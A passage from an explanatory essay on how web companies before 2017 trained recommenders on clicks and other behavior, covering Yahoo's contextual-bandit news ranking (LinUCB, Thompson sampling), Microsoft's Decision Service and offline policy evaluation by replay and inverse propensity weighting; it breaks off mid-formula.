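# Contextual bandits and engagement optimization in news, advertising and recommendation before 2017

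## What recommender systems can learn from people

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a collection too large for anyone to look through. A newspaper may use one to order its front page, and a video service may use one to choose what plays next. Software that selects the advertisement beside a search result does much the same job. Between about 2006 and 2016, large web companies, including Yahoo, Microsoft, Netflix and YouTube, learned to make such choices automatically from what their users did. Chatbot developers later faced a similar problem, because a language model can answer one message in many ways, and somebody has to decide what counts as the better answer before a machine can learn to give it. How much these developers borrowed from the web companies is a historical question, and the answer depends on the kinds of data people leave behind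 and how engineers use them.

Recommendation is necessary because people spend little time choosing. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reported that a typical Netflix member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked over 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. The homepage then had about 40 rows with up to 75 videos in each, which gave it room for some 3,000 entries, and a typical member never looked at most of them on a given evening.

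A recommender system needs a rule that takes in the situation (who is visiting, on what device, at what hour, what the person watched last) and returns an item to show. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a *policy*. "Newest first" is a policy, and so is a neural network with millions of parameters. The service logs whether and how visitors react to what the policy shows them, and engineers use the log to adjust the policy. But the log holds reactions only to items the policy showed. Learning when a system takes one action per situation and never finds out how the others would have done is the *contextual bandit* problem, which Yahoo's engineers took up for their news page. At Netflix, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described a strong feedback loop with the same origin. Videos that members watched a lot were recommended to more members, who then watched them a lot, and most of the company's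 models did not account for this loop.

### Clicks, answers and thumbs

A *behavioral signal* is something a user does for their own reasons, rather than to give feedback, and the system records, such as a click, a play, twenty minutes of viewing or a return visit the next morning. Added up, these signals measure *engagement*, the industry's word for how much people use a product. A *deliberate judgment* is an evaluation a person gives because somebody asked for it, such as a star rating, a survey reply or a paid rater's verdict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" under some of its videos. A *one-tap reaction* is a thumbs-up, like or heart that a user gives without being asked.

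Recommender researchers usually divide feedback into implicit feedback, which covers behavior, and explicit feedback, which covers judgments, but they disagree about where a tap on a like or thumbs button belongs. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky counted the thumbs buttons on TiVo video recorders as explicit. Li and colleagues list likes as implicit, along with clicks and skips. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* (2018), Jannach, Lerche and Zanker agree with Hu about the thumbs buttons and attribute the confusion to the fact that the same algorithms can handle both kinds of data. They also regard the division as a continuum, since a person may give a film five stars mainly as a note to self. Treating taps as a separate category avoids this disagreement, but the better reason to do so is that they differ from both clicks and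 survey answers. A tap evaluates something, which a click does not, but the company can't choose who taps, whereas it can choose at random whom to survey.

The most obvious difference is volume. Every view produces some behavioral data, but Kuaishou showed its question on about 0.5% of video views and got an answer to fewer than 2% of those, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. Taps on feedback buttons are scarce too. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They found thumb ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and attributed this to people having no motive to interrupt their work. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. In the same sessions, their software flagged more than 10,000 cases of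 a user repeating the previous question, a behavioral signal that is usually a bad sign.

Recording behavior takes the company little more than storage, while survey questions try users' patience and paid judgments cost money. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract for comparisons of language-model outputs, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Clicks and similar behavior arrive quickly, but so do some judgments, since a Kuaishou viewer answers the survey question while the video is still running. It may take months to learn whether a subscriber cancels, and, as Nam and colleagues point out, a user's departure doesn't show what went wrong.

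Jannach and colleagues observe that behavioral data comes from all users, while large numbers of ratings often come from a few heavy users, so a model built on ratings alone can over-represent them. Behavioral data is biased toward items that are already popular. People who tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, warns that these ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad exchanges. Survey respondents are also self-selected, but the company knows whom it asked and can partly correct for nonresponse. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes weighting the answers to do this. Paid raters need not be users of the system.

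Each kind of signal leaves something out. The classic account of what behavior leaves out is by Hu and colleagues, who built a television recommender entirely from viewing records. Viewing records don't show dislike, since a viewer who never watched a show may hate it or may never have heard of it. Behavioral data is also noisy, because the television may be on while the viewer sleeps, and a purchase may be a gift. Finally, a larger number in the records does not mean a stronger preference, since a person may watch their favorite film only once and watch a series they merely quite like every week.

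Their remedy was to treat the numbers as degrees of confidence. Let *r* be how many times a user watched a show (0.7 for 70% of it, 2 for two full viewings). The model assumes a preference *p* of 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise, and attaches to it a confidence

*c* = 1 + α*r*,

with α = 40 in their experiments. An unwatched show then counts as "no preference" with confidence 1, and a show watched twice counts as a liking with confidence 81. Training looks for a list of numbers *x* for each user and *y* for each show that make the sum of *c*(*p* − *x*·*y*)² over all pairs as small as possible, plus a penalty against overfitting. A mistake about the show watched twice therefore costs 81 times as much as an equal mistake about the unwatched one. No choice of α, however, reveals whether the viewer was asleep.

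Judgments have different gaps. Jannach and colleagues suspect that many people use stars to rate a film's quality rather than how much they enjoyed it, which would be more useful to the recommender. People can also be satisfied by something false; *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) gives the example of viewers who are happy with flat-earth videos. Reaction taps have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that researchers at Meta trained to predict which chatbot replies would get a "love" reaction. The model did poorly at separating factual replies from false ones, and the replies it scored highly were often warm farewells.

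Li and colleagues found that viewers' behavior and judgment were correlated. Viewers who answered "dissatisfied" had also engaged with that video less than they usually did with others. Meta found a looser match. When its earlier rules of thumb marked a video as fitting a user's interests, the user's answer to a one-question survey agreed only 48.3% of the time. Both companies were arguing that their surveys were valuable, and the two measurements are not comparable. Still, both results are consistent with behavior being decent evidence of satisfaction across many people and videos, but weak evidence of one person's satisfaction with one video.

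### Training target, launch metric and business goal

Besides choosing which signals to collect, a company must decide how to use them. The *training target* is the quantity that engineers fit a model to predict or maximize; in the television recommender, it was the confidence-weighted viewing record. The *launch metric* is the number a company uses to decide whether to put a new model into service. The *business goal* is what the company ultimately wants, usually revenue. People often confuse these, as when they complain that "the algorithm maximizes profit", though profit may appear nowhere in the program.

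In 2015, Netflix engineers trained many variants of a ranking model on viewing data up to a certain day, then checked how high each variant ranked the videos that members played in the next two days. They put the better variants into an *A/B test*, a randomized experiment that serves different versions of a product to different users and compares the outcomes. Netflix's tests typically ran for two to six months and compared hours of viewing and cancellations. The company's goal was subscription revenue. Improvement on one measure often didn't carry over to the next. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt saw many variants that got members to use one part of the page more without raising total viewing, and others that raised total viewing too little to affect cancellations. Scores on old data also predicted A/B test results less well than they would have liked.

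Changes in *retention* (the share of members who stay) are hard to detect, partly because the test needs so many members. Suppose half the members in each group still subscribe when the test ends. With *n* members per group, the smallest difference in retention that passes the usual significance test is 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points therefore takes about two million members per group. Netflix had 65 million members and could just manage such a test, but most companies could not. Netflix also used viewing time as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, because improvements in viewing time were strongly correlated with improvements in retention. The most familiar proxy on the web is *click-through rate* (CTR), the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the site showed it, so 40 clicks from 1,000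 showings make a CTR of 4%.

An invented example shows how a recommender's training target, the metric used to judge it and the publisher's goal can conflict. On a snowy morning, a local newspaper that depends on subscriptions publishes a plain list of closed schools. The site shows the link 10,000 times and 3,000 people click, a CTR of 30% where an ordinary story gets 4%. A model trained to maximize clicks will push lists like this to the top. But parents find their school in ten seconds and leave, so if the paper's metric for new models is minutes per visit, a model that favors such lists may well lose its A/B test. Yet the list serves the paper's goal of keeping subscribers, because it is one of the reasons those parents pay for the paper, and over the year it helps renewals. If the paper replaced the list with a forty-page slideshow of celebrity kitchens, clicks and minutes would both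 rise, but some subscribers would start to doubt that the paper was worth paying for.

A company can use the same signal as a training target or as a metric. *USM* (2024), a paper on surveys inside a video feed, lists both uses for one questionnaire. Engineers can track the answers over time and compare them across A/B test groups, or they can train a model on them. The fact that a company surveys its users therefore doesn't show what its models learn from. A service could ask people every day how they liked its videos, cancel launches that lower the score, and still train on clicks alone. YouTube went further and trained a model to predict survey answers for all viewers, including the many who never fill one in. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as signals for recommendation "far from pervasive".

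### The question about language models

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses people's deliberate judgments to train language models. Usually, people read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score any reply, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. The comparisons are also a proxy. Lambert explains that they stand in for human preferences because nobody can write those preferences down as a formula, and that the data for the most popular models comes from professional workforces.

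Training language models by asking people for their judgments looks like a departure from recommenders that learn from clicks. One explanation is that the web industry usually trained on behavior, and developers of language models would have done the same if something from outside had not led them to ask people instead.

1. *Before 2017, companies trained their production recommenders mainly on behavioral signals.* Published research is a poor guide here. Parra, Karatzoglou and colleagues, in *Implicit Feedback Recommendation via Implicit-to-Explicit Ordinal Logistic Regression Mapping*, described ratings and other explicit feedback as scarce and yet the most popular input to state-of-the-art algorithms, while *BPR* (2012) put most real-world feedback on the implicit side. Better evidence is in the companies' own accounts of what their models predicted. A major service that trained on stars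 or surveys would count against the claim, and Netflix, with its public prize for predicting star ratings, is the obvious place to look.

2. *The companies had practical reasons for this, beyond imitating one another.* Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports experiments in which users whose feeds were in order of predicted engagement showed substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. That is a strong reason to prefer behavior to no ranking at all. It is a weaker reason to prefer behavior to judgments, given that *Retentive Relevance* (2025) found a survey measure better than engagement signals at predicting whether people would return the next day. The claim needs evidence about cost, volume or speed as companies weighed them at the time.

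3. *Developers of language models inherited the habit, or would have.* Whether they inherited it is a matter of record: either they trained on clicks, session lengths and return visits or they did not. "Would have" is harder, since it concerns something that may never have happened. The nearest thing to a test is what developers did once they had millions of users and the logs to go with them.

4. *Deliberate comparisons needed a push from outside the habit.* This would fail if engineers with ordinary product aims had come to paid comparisons by themselves, for instance because a model without users has no clicks to learn from. It would gain support if the people who introduced comparisons had other aims, and had behavioral data within reach and passed it over.

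## Choosing news articles by clicks: contextual bandits at Yahoo

Yahoo's front page is an early and very large example of a company training on clicks. Its most prominent panel, the Today Module, held four articles, and for years editors had decided which articles to run and where. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes the software that Yahoo's engineers had built by 2008 to place the articles. Editors kept a pool of 16 live articles, and the software chose from it for several hundred million visits a day to maximize the click-through rate.

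### Why collaborative filtering struggles with news

The standard recommender of the time used *collaborative filtering*, which looks for people with overlapping histories and recommends to each of them what the others chose. The television recommender in the previous section worked this way. The method needs a fairly stable catalog and users with a history, which Yahoo lacked. An article stayed in the pool for only six to eight hours, so by the time Yahoo could tell from its logs what sort of person read it, the article was nearly due to be removed. Many visitors also had no reading history, which researchers call the *cold-start* problem.

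Google News managed to use collaborative filtering, but it was choosing from a vast collection of stories from sites all over the world, too many to track each one closely. Yahoo had only 16 articles to choose from, so it could measure how each one was doing.

The engineers had first tried to predict clicks from old logs, using the visitor's age, gender, location and interests and the article's category and keywords, but the predictions were poor. Two sports stories with the same features could have very different click rates, and a single story's rate changed with the hour and fell as the same visitors saw it again. The logs also contained reactions only to articles that editors had chosen. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tracked each article's click rate live, updating the estimates every five minutes.

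The site has to show an article to people to measure its click rate. Visitors who see an untested article don't see the current favorite, and most untested articles turn out to be worse. Showing items that don't currently look best, in order to learn about them, is called *exploration*, and showing the current favorite is called *exploitation*.

### The bandit problem

Statisticians had studied this trade-off for decades as the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated Yahoo's articles as the machines and gave the gambler some information before each pull. Their contextual bandit runs through the same steps at every visit *t*:

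1. The system observes the *context*, which consists of the current visitor, the set of available articles, and a list of numbers *x* for each article *a* that describes the visitor and the article.
2. It picks one article, the *action*.
3. It receives a *reward* *r*, which is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing about what the visitor would have done with any other article.
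4. It uses the new observation to improve its next choices.

With this reward, an article's expected payoff is its click-through rate, and maximizing total reward means maximizing total clicks. Theorists measure performance by *regret*, the expected reward that the system loses by not always knowing the best choice. Over *T* visits it is

*R*(*T*) = E[Σ *r*(*t*, *a*\*)] − E[Σ *r*(*t*, *a*)],

where *a* is the article the system shows at visit *t*, *a*\* is the article with the highest expected payoff for that visitor, and each sum runs over all *T* visits. If the best article would get clicks from 5% of visitors and the system keeps showing one that gets 4%, regret grows by ten clicks per thousand visits. A good algorithm need not avoid regret altogether, which is impossible, but its regret per visit should shrink toward zero.

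### From epsilon-greedy to LinUCB

The simplest reasonable algorithm is *epsilon-greedy*. It estimates each article's click rate as clicks divided by views. With probability 1 − ε it shows the article with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it shows one at random. Every article keeps getting some views, so all the estimates eventually become accurate. The drawback is that the random choice ignores past results, so an article that 10,000 people have seen and few have clicked is as likely to be picked as one that arrived a minute ago.

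*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms give those views to articles where they are more informative. They add a bonus that is larger for articles with fewer views to each article's estimate, and always show the article with the highest total. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the bonus was α/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the site has shown the article and α sets how much the algorithm explores. An article can therefore be chosen because its estimate is high or because it has had few views. In the second case, the extra views soon make the estimate accurate enough to tell whether the article was a good choice.

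Neither algorithm uses any information about the visitor. *LinUCB*, which Li and colleagues introduced, does. It assumes that the chance of a click on article *a* is a weighted sum of the visitor's features, *x*·θ, with a separate list of weights θ for each article. For every article it stores a matrix *A*, which records what kinds of visitors have seen the article, and a vector *b*, which records what kinds have clicked. A new article starts with *A* equal to the identity matrix *I* and *b* equal to zero. At each visit, the algorithm does the following:

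1. For each article, it computes the estimate θ̂ = *A*⁻¹*b*. This is *ridge regression*, an ordinary least-squares fit with a pull toward zero, so that a handful of clicks cannot produce wild weights.
2. It gives each article the score *x*·θ̂ + α√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*). The first term is the predicted click rate for this visitor, and the second is the confidence bonus.
3. It shows the article with the highest score and observes the reward *r*.
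4. For that article only, it adds *xx*ᵀ to *A* and *r**x* to *b*.

The arithmetic is simple with a single feature that equals 1 for everybody. Then *A* is the number of views plus one, *b* is the number of clicks, and the bonus is α/√*A*. If α = 0.2, an article with 5 clicks in 99 views has *A* = 100, an estimate of 5/100 = 0.05, a bonus of 0.2/10 = 0.02, and a score of 0.07. A newer article with no clicks in 3 views has *A* = 4, an estimate of 0, and a bonus of 0.2/2 = 0.10. Its score is therefore 0.10, so the algorithm shows it instead of the older article.

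If visitors keep ignoring the newer article, its score after seven views is 0.2/√8, or about 0.071, still just above the older article's 0.07. After eight views it falls to 0.2/√9, or about 0.067, and the older article is shown instead. The older article's bonus then shrinks with each view. If its click rate stays at 5%, its score drops below 0.067 after about 45 more views, and the newer article is shown once more. If instead somebody clicks on the newer article on its fourth view, its score rises to 1/5 + 0.2/√5, or about 0.29. Even with no further clicks, it stays on the page until it has had 29 views.

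With α fixed at 0.2, the algorithm in this example can also permanently drop a good article. The newer article's score falls to 0.05 after 15 views without a click, and the older article never scores that low while its click rate holds, so the algorithm stops showing the newer one. Yet an article with a true click rate of 10% has about a one-in-five chance of getting no clicks in 15 views. Theorists avoid such mistakes by making the bonus grow slowly with time. The best-known guarantees for UCB, under which total regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, depend on this growth. The theory behind LinUCB also calls for a much larger α, about 2.4 for 95% confidence. That value would raise the newer article's bonus to 1.2, even though a click rate can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues instead tuned α on data.

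When LinUCB uses several features, the bonus depends on who is visiting. Suppose there are two features, one for sports fans and one for finance readers, and the site has shown an article to 99 sports fans and no one else. The bonus is 0.02 for the next sports fan but the full 0.2 for a finance reader, because the algorithm has no data on how finance readers respond to the article.

This version of LinUCB is called *disjoint* because clicks on one article don't affect its predictions for the others. A *hybrid* version adds weights that all articles share. If young visitors click on the first few technology stories, the hybrid version can use those clicks to predict that they will click on the next one before anyone has seen it.

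### The 2010 experiment

To compare the algorithms, Li and colleagues needed records from visitors who had seen articles at random. In May 2009, Yahoo served a random article from the editors' pool on a randomly chosen share of visits. The researchers used about 4.7 million of these events, from May 1, to tune ε and α, and about 36 million from May 3 to 9 for the evaluation ("over 33 million" in the paper's abstract). They ran each algorithm over the log and counted only the events in which it chose the article the visitor had seen.

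Yahoo held more than 1,000 facts about each visitor, including gender, age band, location and past activity on its sites. The researchers reduced these to six numbers. They used clicks from September 2008 to sort visitors into five groups with similar tastes. Five of the numbers measured how closely a visitor resembled each group, and the sixth was a constant.

Yahoo did not want to publish its real click rates, so the paper reports *relative CTR*, an algorithm's click-through rate divided by that of a policy that picks articles at random. The researchers imagined that the algorithm would explore on a small share of traffic, and that the site would always show the article with the highest current CTR estimate on a larger share. The table gives results for the larger share. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the events, which imitates a site with so many articles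 that each gets few views.

| Algorithm | Uses visitor features | Relative CTR, all data | Relative CTR, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 (−0.1%) | 1.354 (+9.7%) |
| Epsilon-greedy, disjoint | Yes | 1.769 (+10.8%) | 1.262 (+2.3%) |
| LinUCB, disjoint | Yes | 1.795 (+12.5%) | 1.382 (+12.0%) |
| Epsilon-greedy, hybrid | Yes | 1.739 (+9.0%) | 1.342 (+8.8%) |
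| LinUCB, hybrid | Yes | 1.730 (+8.4%) | 1.482 (+20.1%) |

The headline result is disjoint LinUCB's 12.5% gain in click rate over plain epsilon-greedy. Epsilon-greedy with the same six features gained 10.8%, and LinUCB's click rate was only 1.5% higher than that. With plenty of data, then, nearly all the benefit came from personalization, and random exploration was enough to learn what each group liked. A policy that ignored visitors but knew every article's overall click rate in advance would have scored 1.615, so better exploration alone could not have produced the gain from personalization.

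When data was scarce, exploration mattered about as much as personalization. UCB without features gained 9.7%, hybrid epsilon-greedy gained 8.8%, and hybrid LinUCB, which combines both advantages, gained 20.1%. Smarter exploration also lost fewer clicks during learning. On the small share of traffic where the algorithms explored, UCB without features scored 1.569 with all the data, against 1.326 for epsilon-greedy, because it less often showed articles already known to be bad.

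Each figure comes from a single run. Li and colleagues argue that the large number of events makes the figures reliable, which seems fair for the 10% differences. The 1.5% difference is less secure, especially as some results for the exploring traffic fluctuate as the amount of data changes. Ranking the two disjoint algorithms on this evidence alone would be unwise.

### What the editors contributed

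Two years earlier, Agarwal and colleagues had put a simpler system than LinUCB on the live page. It showed articles in rotation to a small random share of visitors and showed everyone else the article with the highest estimated click rate, which amounts to epsilon-greedy. The estimates came from a more sophisticated part of the system, a time-series model that tracked how each article's click rate rose or fell and gave more weight to recent views. The team had tried adapting a standard UCB algorithm, but it performed poorly. Agarwal, Chen and Elango (2009), in *Explore/Exploit Schemes for Web Content Optimization*, also found existing bandit methods unsatisfactory for web publishing and proposed new ones.

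In a month-long test on live traffic, three versions of the plain system got 30% to 60% more clicks than the editors' own placement, mainly because more people clicked at least once. In a 2011 lecture titled *Recommender Systems*, Agarwal quotes Yahoo's chief executive, Carol Bartz, as saying that click rates in the module had more than doubled since the company paired its technology with "editorial expertise".

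Editors chose the articles, removed fading ones, kept the mix in line with what the researchers call the site's "voice", and could force breaking news into the top spot. The algorithm could choose only from articles they had approved. Their judgment therefore shaped the system's output a great deal through the list of candidates, but the model learned only from clicks. This made clicks a much safer target than they would be on an open platform, since the worst the algorithm could do was favor the least worthy of 16 respectable articles.

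The editors also limited what personalization could achieve by picking stories with broad appeal. Two of the three versions in the live test took account of age and gender, and to the researchers' surprise they did no better than the version that treated everyone alike. Some articles did appeal to one group in particular, with a click rate there at least twice their overall rate, but when such an article was in the pool, there was usually another that all groups liked better. The researchers estimated that perfect targeting by age and gender would have added about 1% to clicks.

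This is hard to reconcile with the gain of about 10% that Li and colleagues found from visitor features in 2009. They had formed their groups from clicking behavior instead of age and gender, which probably helped, although the earlier team had also tried behavioral features on live traffic and seen no significant improvement. The pool of articles may have become more varied by 2009. The 10% figure also comes from logs, while the earlier result comes from a live test. For a site with a small, edited pool, the live result deserves at least as much weight.

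### Thompson sampling and the Decision Service

UCB algorithms always make the same choice given the same data, which is a problem in practice. A real website updates its model every few minutes, and between updates a UCB algorithm sends every similar visitor to the same article, even if it picked that article only because it had little data on it.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this by choosing each article with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. For each article, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its possible click rates. At every visit it draws one value from each distribution and shows the article with the highest draw. In the example above, if every click rate is considered equally likely at first, the article with no clicks in 3 views would get a higher draw than the one with 5 clicks in 99 views about 79% of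 the time. The other 21% of visitors would see the older article, so fewer clicks would be lost if the newer one turned out to be worse.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), Chapelle and Li compared Thompson sampling with UCB in simulations with a changing set of ten items and a million visits. When feedback arrived after every visit, UCB had a regret of about 24,000 clicks and Thompson sampling about 9,000. When it arrived only once every 1,000 visits, regret was about 226,000 clicks for UCB and 59,000 for Thompson sampling. On 34 million random events from Yahoo's front page in June 2009, UCB performed well with updates every ten minutes but got worse as the delay grew, and Thompson sampling was clearly better with an hour's delay.

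Their third test, which used real advertisements and web pages with simulated clicks, gives some reason to doubt how much exploration matters. An algorithm that never explored on purpose lost 5.0% of the achievable click rate, compared with 3.7% for the best version of Thompson sampling and 32% for random choice. Epsilon-greedy did no better than not exploring. Chapelle and Li suggest that the variety of visitors and pages made the system try different advertisements anyway.

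Microsoft later turned these methods into a general product called the Decision Service. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe its use on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. (This is Alekh Agarwal; the Yahoo researcher is Deepak Agarwal.) The division of labor was the same as at Yahoo. Editors selected and ranked a few dozen articles and could lock some in place, and the service reordered the rest to increase clicks, using epsilon-greedy with ε at 33%. The editors' order had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning, but in live tests the service raised click rates by more than 25% in one section of the page and by 5.3% in another that had ten times the traffic. Early in 2016, MSN made it the default for all logged-in users.

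The MSN data also shows how quickly news goes stale. A policy trained on one day's clicks and not updated got only 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on the new day's clicks, and only 46% as many on the third day. Wang (2021) notes in *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* that contextual bandit algorithms generally assume the same context always brings the same expected reward. LinUCB accordingly gives a click from this morning as much weight as one from a minute ago. Microsoft's engineers trained their policy continuously and reset the learning rate every day so that new data could quickly outweigh old. They also waited ten minutes before recording the outcome of any view, because otherwise articles that attract fast clicks, such as clickbait, would look better than they were.

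### Why clicks, and what a click leaves out

Yahoo's researchers treated clicks as a proxy for what the company ultimately wanted. In the 2011 lecture, Agarwal gives the goal as user engagement, on the theory that happy users stay longer, come back more often and bring in revenue. Of the proxies he lists, click rate is the most widely used "despite imperfections", time spent on the article is important but little studied, and what people do after a click is hard to model. *Content Recommendation on Web Portals* (2013), a review of the field, adds that people browsing a front page, unlike people typing a search, have not said what they want, so their clicks are the main evidence of it.

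Speed and volume were also practical reasons to prefer behavior to surveys for this job, though the Yahoo papers do not discuss surveys as an alternative. In the random share of traffic, each article got 300 to 400 views every five minutes, or at most about 38,000 over an eight-hour lifetime. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one survey answer per 10,000 views, that would have produced fewer than four answers per article over its entire lifetime. Yahoo could have collected more answers by surveying readers more often, but that would have bothered them.

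The drawback is that every click counts the same. The reward is 1 whether the visitor reads the whole story and sends it to a friend or leaves in disgust after a sentence. Agarwal gives an example in which one article has a click rate of 5% and each click is worth 5 units, in revenue or some other benefit, while another has a click rate of 4.9% and each click is worth 10. A system that maximizes clicks will show the first and earn 25 units per 100 visits. Showing the second would lose one click per thousand visits but earn 49 units per 100 visits. *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011) proposes choosing articles to jointly optimize clicks and what follows them, including reading time and revenue.

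Even a reward that includes what readers do after clicking omits the effect of today's choice on later visits, because the bandit adds up rewards as though the article it shows now had no influence on who comes back or in what mood. This was slightly false even at Yahoo, where showing an article left fewer readers who hadn't seen it and so lowered its click rate. The engineers tracked the decline and added a rule against showing people an article they had first seen more than an hour before. They had no such rule for a reader who clicks on three disappointing headlines and gradually stops visiting. Full reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximize reward over a whole sequence of actions and could in principle learn to avoid driving readers away, but they need to connect a choice with consequences that may appear weeks later.

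The little evidence from these systems suggests that the omission did no harm. In the MSN tests, the number of sessions per user and their average length held steady or rose along with clicks, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the click rate was in line with longer-term goals "in this case". However, editors had already approved the articles, and the larger of the two reported gains came from a two-week experiment, much shorter than Netflix's tests of retention.

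## Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

The click rates for LinUCB and its rivals in Yahoo's 2010 experiment came from a log rather than live pages. A live test would have meant building every algorithm into Yahoo's servers and showing readers the bad ones' choices. An engineer with twenty ideas would rather try them on last month's records and save the live test for the best two. This approach, called *off-policy* or *counterfactual evaluation*, uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed.

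A new policy's results are hard to estimate from old logs because the logs contain a reward only for the item shown, the same limitation that makes this a bandit problem. If a visitor saw a story about taxes and the new policy would have shown a football story, the log doesn't contain the visitor's response to the football story. The missing rewards are also not random, because the *logging policy* (the policy running at the time) determined which items each visitor saw. If it showed the football story mostly to football fans, the story's click rate in the log will overestimate how often other visitors would click on it.

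One way to evaluate a new policy is to fit a model that predicts any visitor's response to any article, then run the policy against this simulator. Li, Chu and colleagues objected in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2011) that simulators are hard to build and that their errors carry over into the results. They preferred to use only actual responses.

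### Replay

Their method, *replay*, needs a log from a period when the site chose among *K* articles at random, with equal probability. It goes through the log one event at a time:

1. Take the next event: a visitor, the article on display, and a click or no click.
2. Run the new algorithm on this visitor, using only what it has learned from the events kept so far, and note which article it picks.
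3. If it picks the article in the log, keep the event, count any click, and let the algorithm learn from it.
4. If it picks a different article, skip the event and leave the algorithm unchanged.

The estimated click-through rate is the number of clicks in the kept events divided by the number of kept events.

This works because the site chose articles at random, regardless of the visitor. Whichever article the algorithm picks, it matches the logged one with probability 1/*K*. The kept visitors are therefore a random sample of all visitors, and each of them saw the article that the algorithm would have shown. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of kept events is exactly as likely as it would have been in a live run. The proof also covers algorithms that learn as they go, because they don't update on skipped events.

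Replay throws away (*K* − 1)/*K* of the data. With *K* = 20 articles, a log of 40 million events shrinks to about 2 million. That is still plenty, since at a true click rate of 4%, the standard error would be about 0.014 percentage points. A video site choosing among 10,000 items would keep only 4,000 events from a log of the same size, and the standard error would rise to 0.3 points. To collect that log, the site would also have to show randomly chosen videos to a great many people.

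Replay can be right on average and still be inaccurate in a single run, as a counterexample from Li and colleagues shows. Everybody clicks on one of two articles when shown it, and nobody clicks on the other. An algorithm permanently chooses one article based on a yes-or-no fact about the first visitor that is as random as a coin toss. Its expected click rate is 50%, but any single run gives either 100% or 0%, however long the log. Averaging many runs helps if they begin with different visitors. A live test of this algorithm would have the same defect, so the problem comes less from replay than from algorithms whose results depend entirely on early luck. For some algorithms, including a standard form of UCB, theorists can prove that this does not happen.

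### The test at Yahoo

Li and colleagues checked replay against live results. From November 1 to 10, 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors, which produced about 40 million events, with some 20 articles available at any moment. A second group saw the article with the highest estimated click rate, and the estimates were updated every five minutes. The researchers recorded the article chosen in each five-minute period and replayed those choices on the random group's log.

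People in the second group often saw the same article several times in a row and became less likely to click on it, which happened much less in the random group. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of an article by the same person as one. After this adjustment, the offline and online click rates nearly matched, both for individual articles with more than 20,000 views in the second group and for the whole policy on each of the ten days. The error also shrank as the amount of data grew, at about the rate the theory predicts.

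This policy was a fixed list of choices. Comparing offline and live results was harder for algorithms that learn, because editors sometimes forced an article onto the page and the log did not record when. These interventions changed the live click rate by a factor that varied from day to day. Li and colleagues assumed that the factor was about the same for every algorithm on a given day, so they divided each algorithm's offline click rate by its live rate and checked whether two algorithms had the same ratio on the same day.

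One test compared a simple model, which showed everyone the most popular article, with one that picked the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups. Over 16 days in May 2009, a line fitted to the two models' ratios had a slope of 1.019, where 1 would mean that replay treated the models alike. A second test compared the simple model with a fully personalized one over 18 days in 2010, and the slope was 1.113.

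Li and colleagues conclude that replay gives reliable comparisons between models. The 2009 result supports this conclusion, but the 2010 result supports it less well. If the fitted line passes through the origin, replay's bias favored one model over the other by about 11%, which is about as large as the entire gain from personalization in the LinUCB experiment. Replay could evidently be used to identify a bad algorithm, but a live test was still the safer way to choose between two good ones.

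### Inverse propensity weighting

Most companies do not want to show random items to millions of people, but their policies are often partly random, as epsilon-greedy is. *Inverse propensity weighting*, usually abbreviated IPS (for inverse propensity scoring), can use logs from these policies as they are. The system only has to record the *propensity* of each item it shows, which is the probability with which it chose that item for that visitor.

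Let π₀(*a*|*x*) be the probability that the logging policy shows item *a* to visitor *x*, let π(*a*|*x*) be the same probability under the new policy, and let *q*(*x*, *a*) be the expected reward. The new policy's value is

*V*(π) = E[Σ π(*a*|*x*) *q*(*x*, *a*)],

where the sum runs over items and the expectation over visitors. Multiplying and dividing by π₀ changes nothing:

*V*(π) = E[Σ π₀(*a*|*x*) · (π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)) · *q*(*x*, *a*)].

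But the expression is now an average over the items that the *logging* policy shows, and the log is a sample of just those. An average over its *n* events therefore estimates *V*(π):

*V̂*(π) = (1/*n*) Σ *rᵢ* · π(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)/*pᵢ*,

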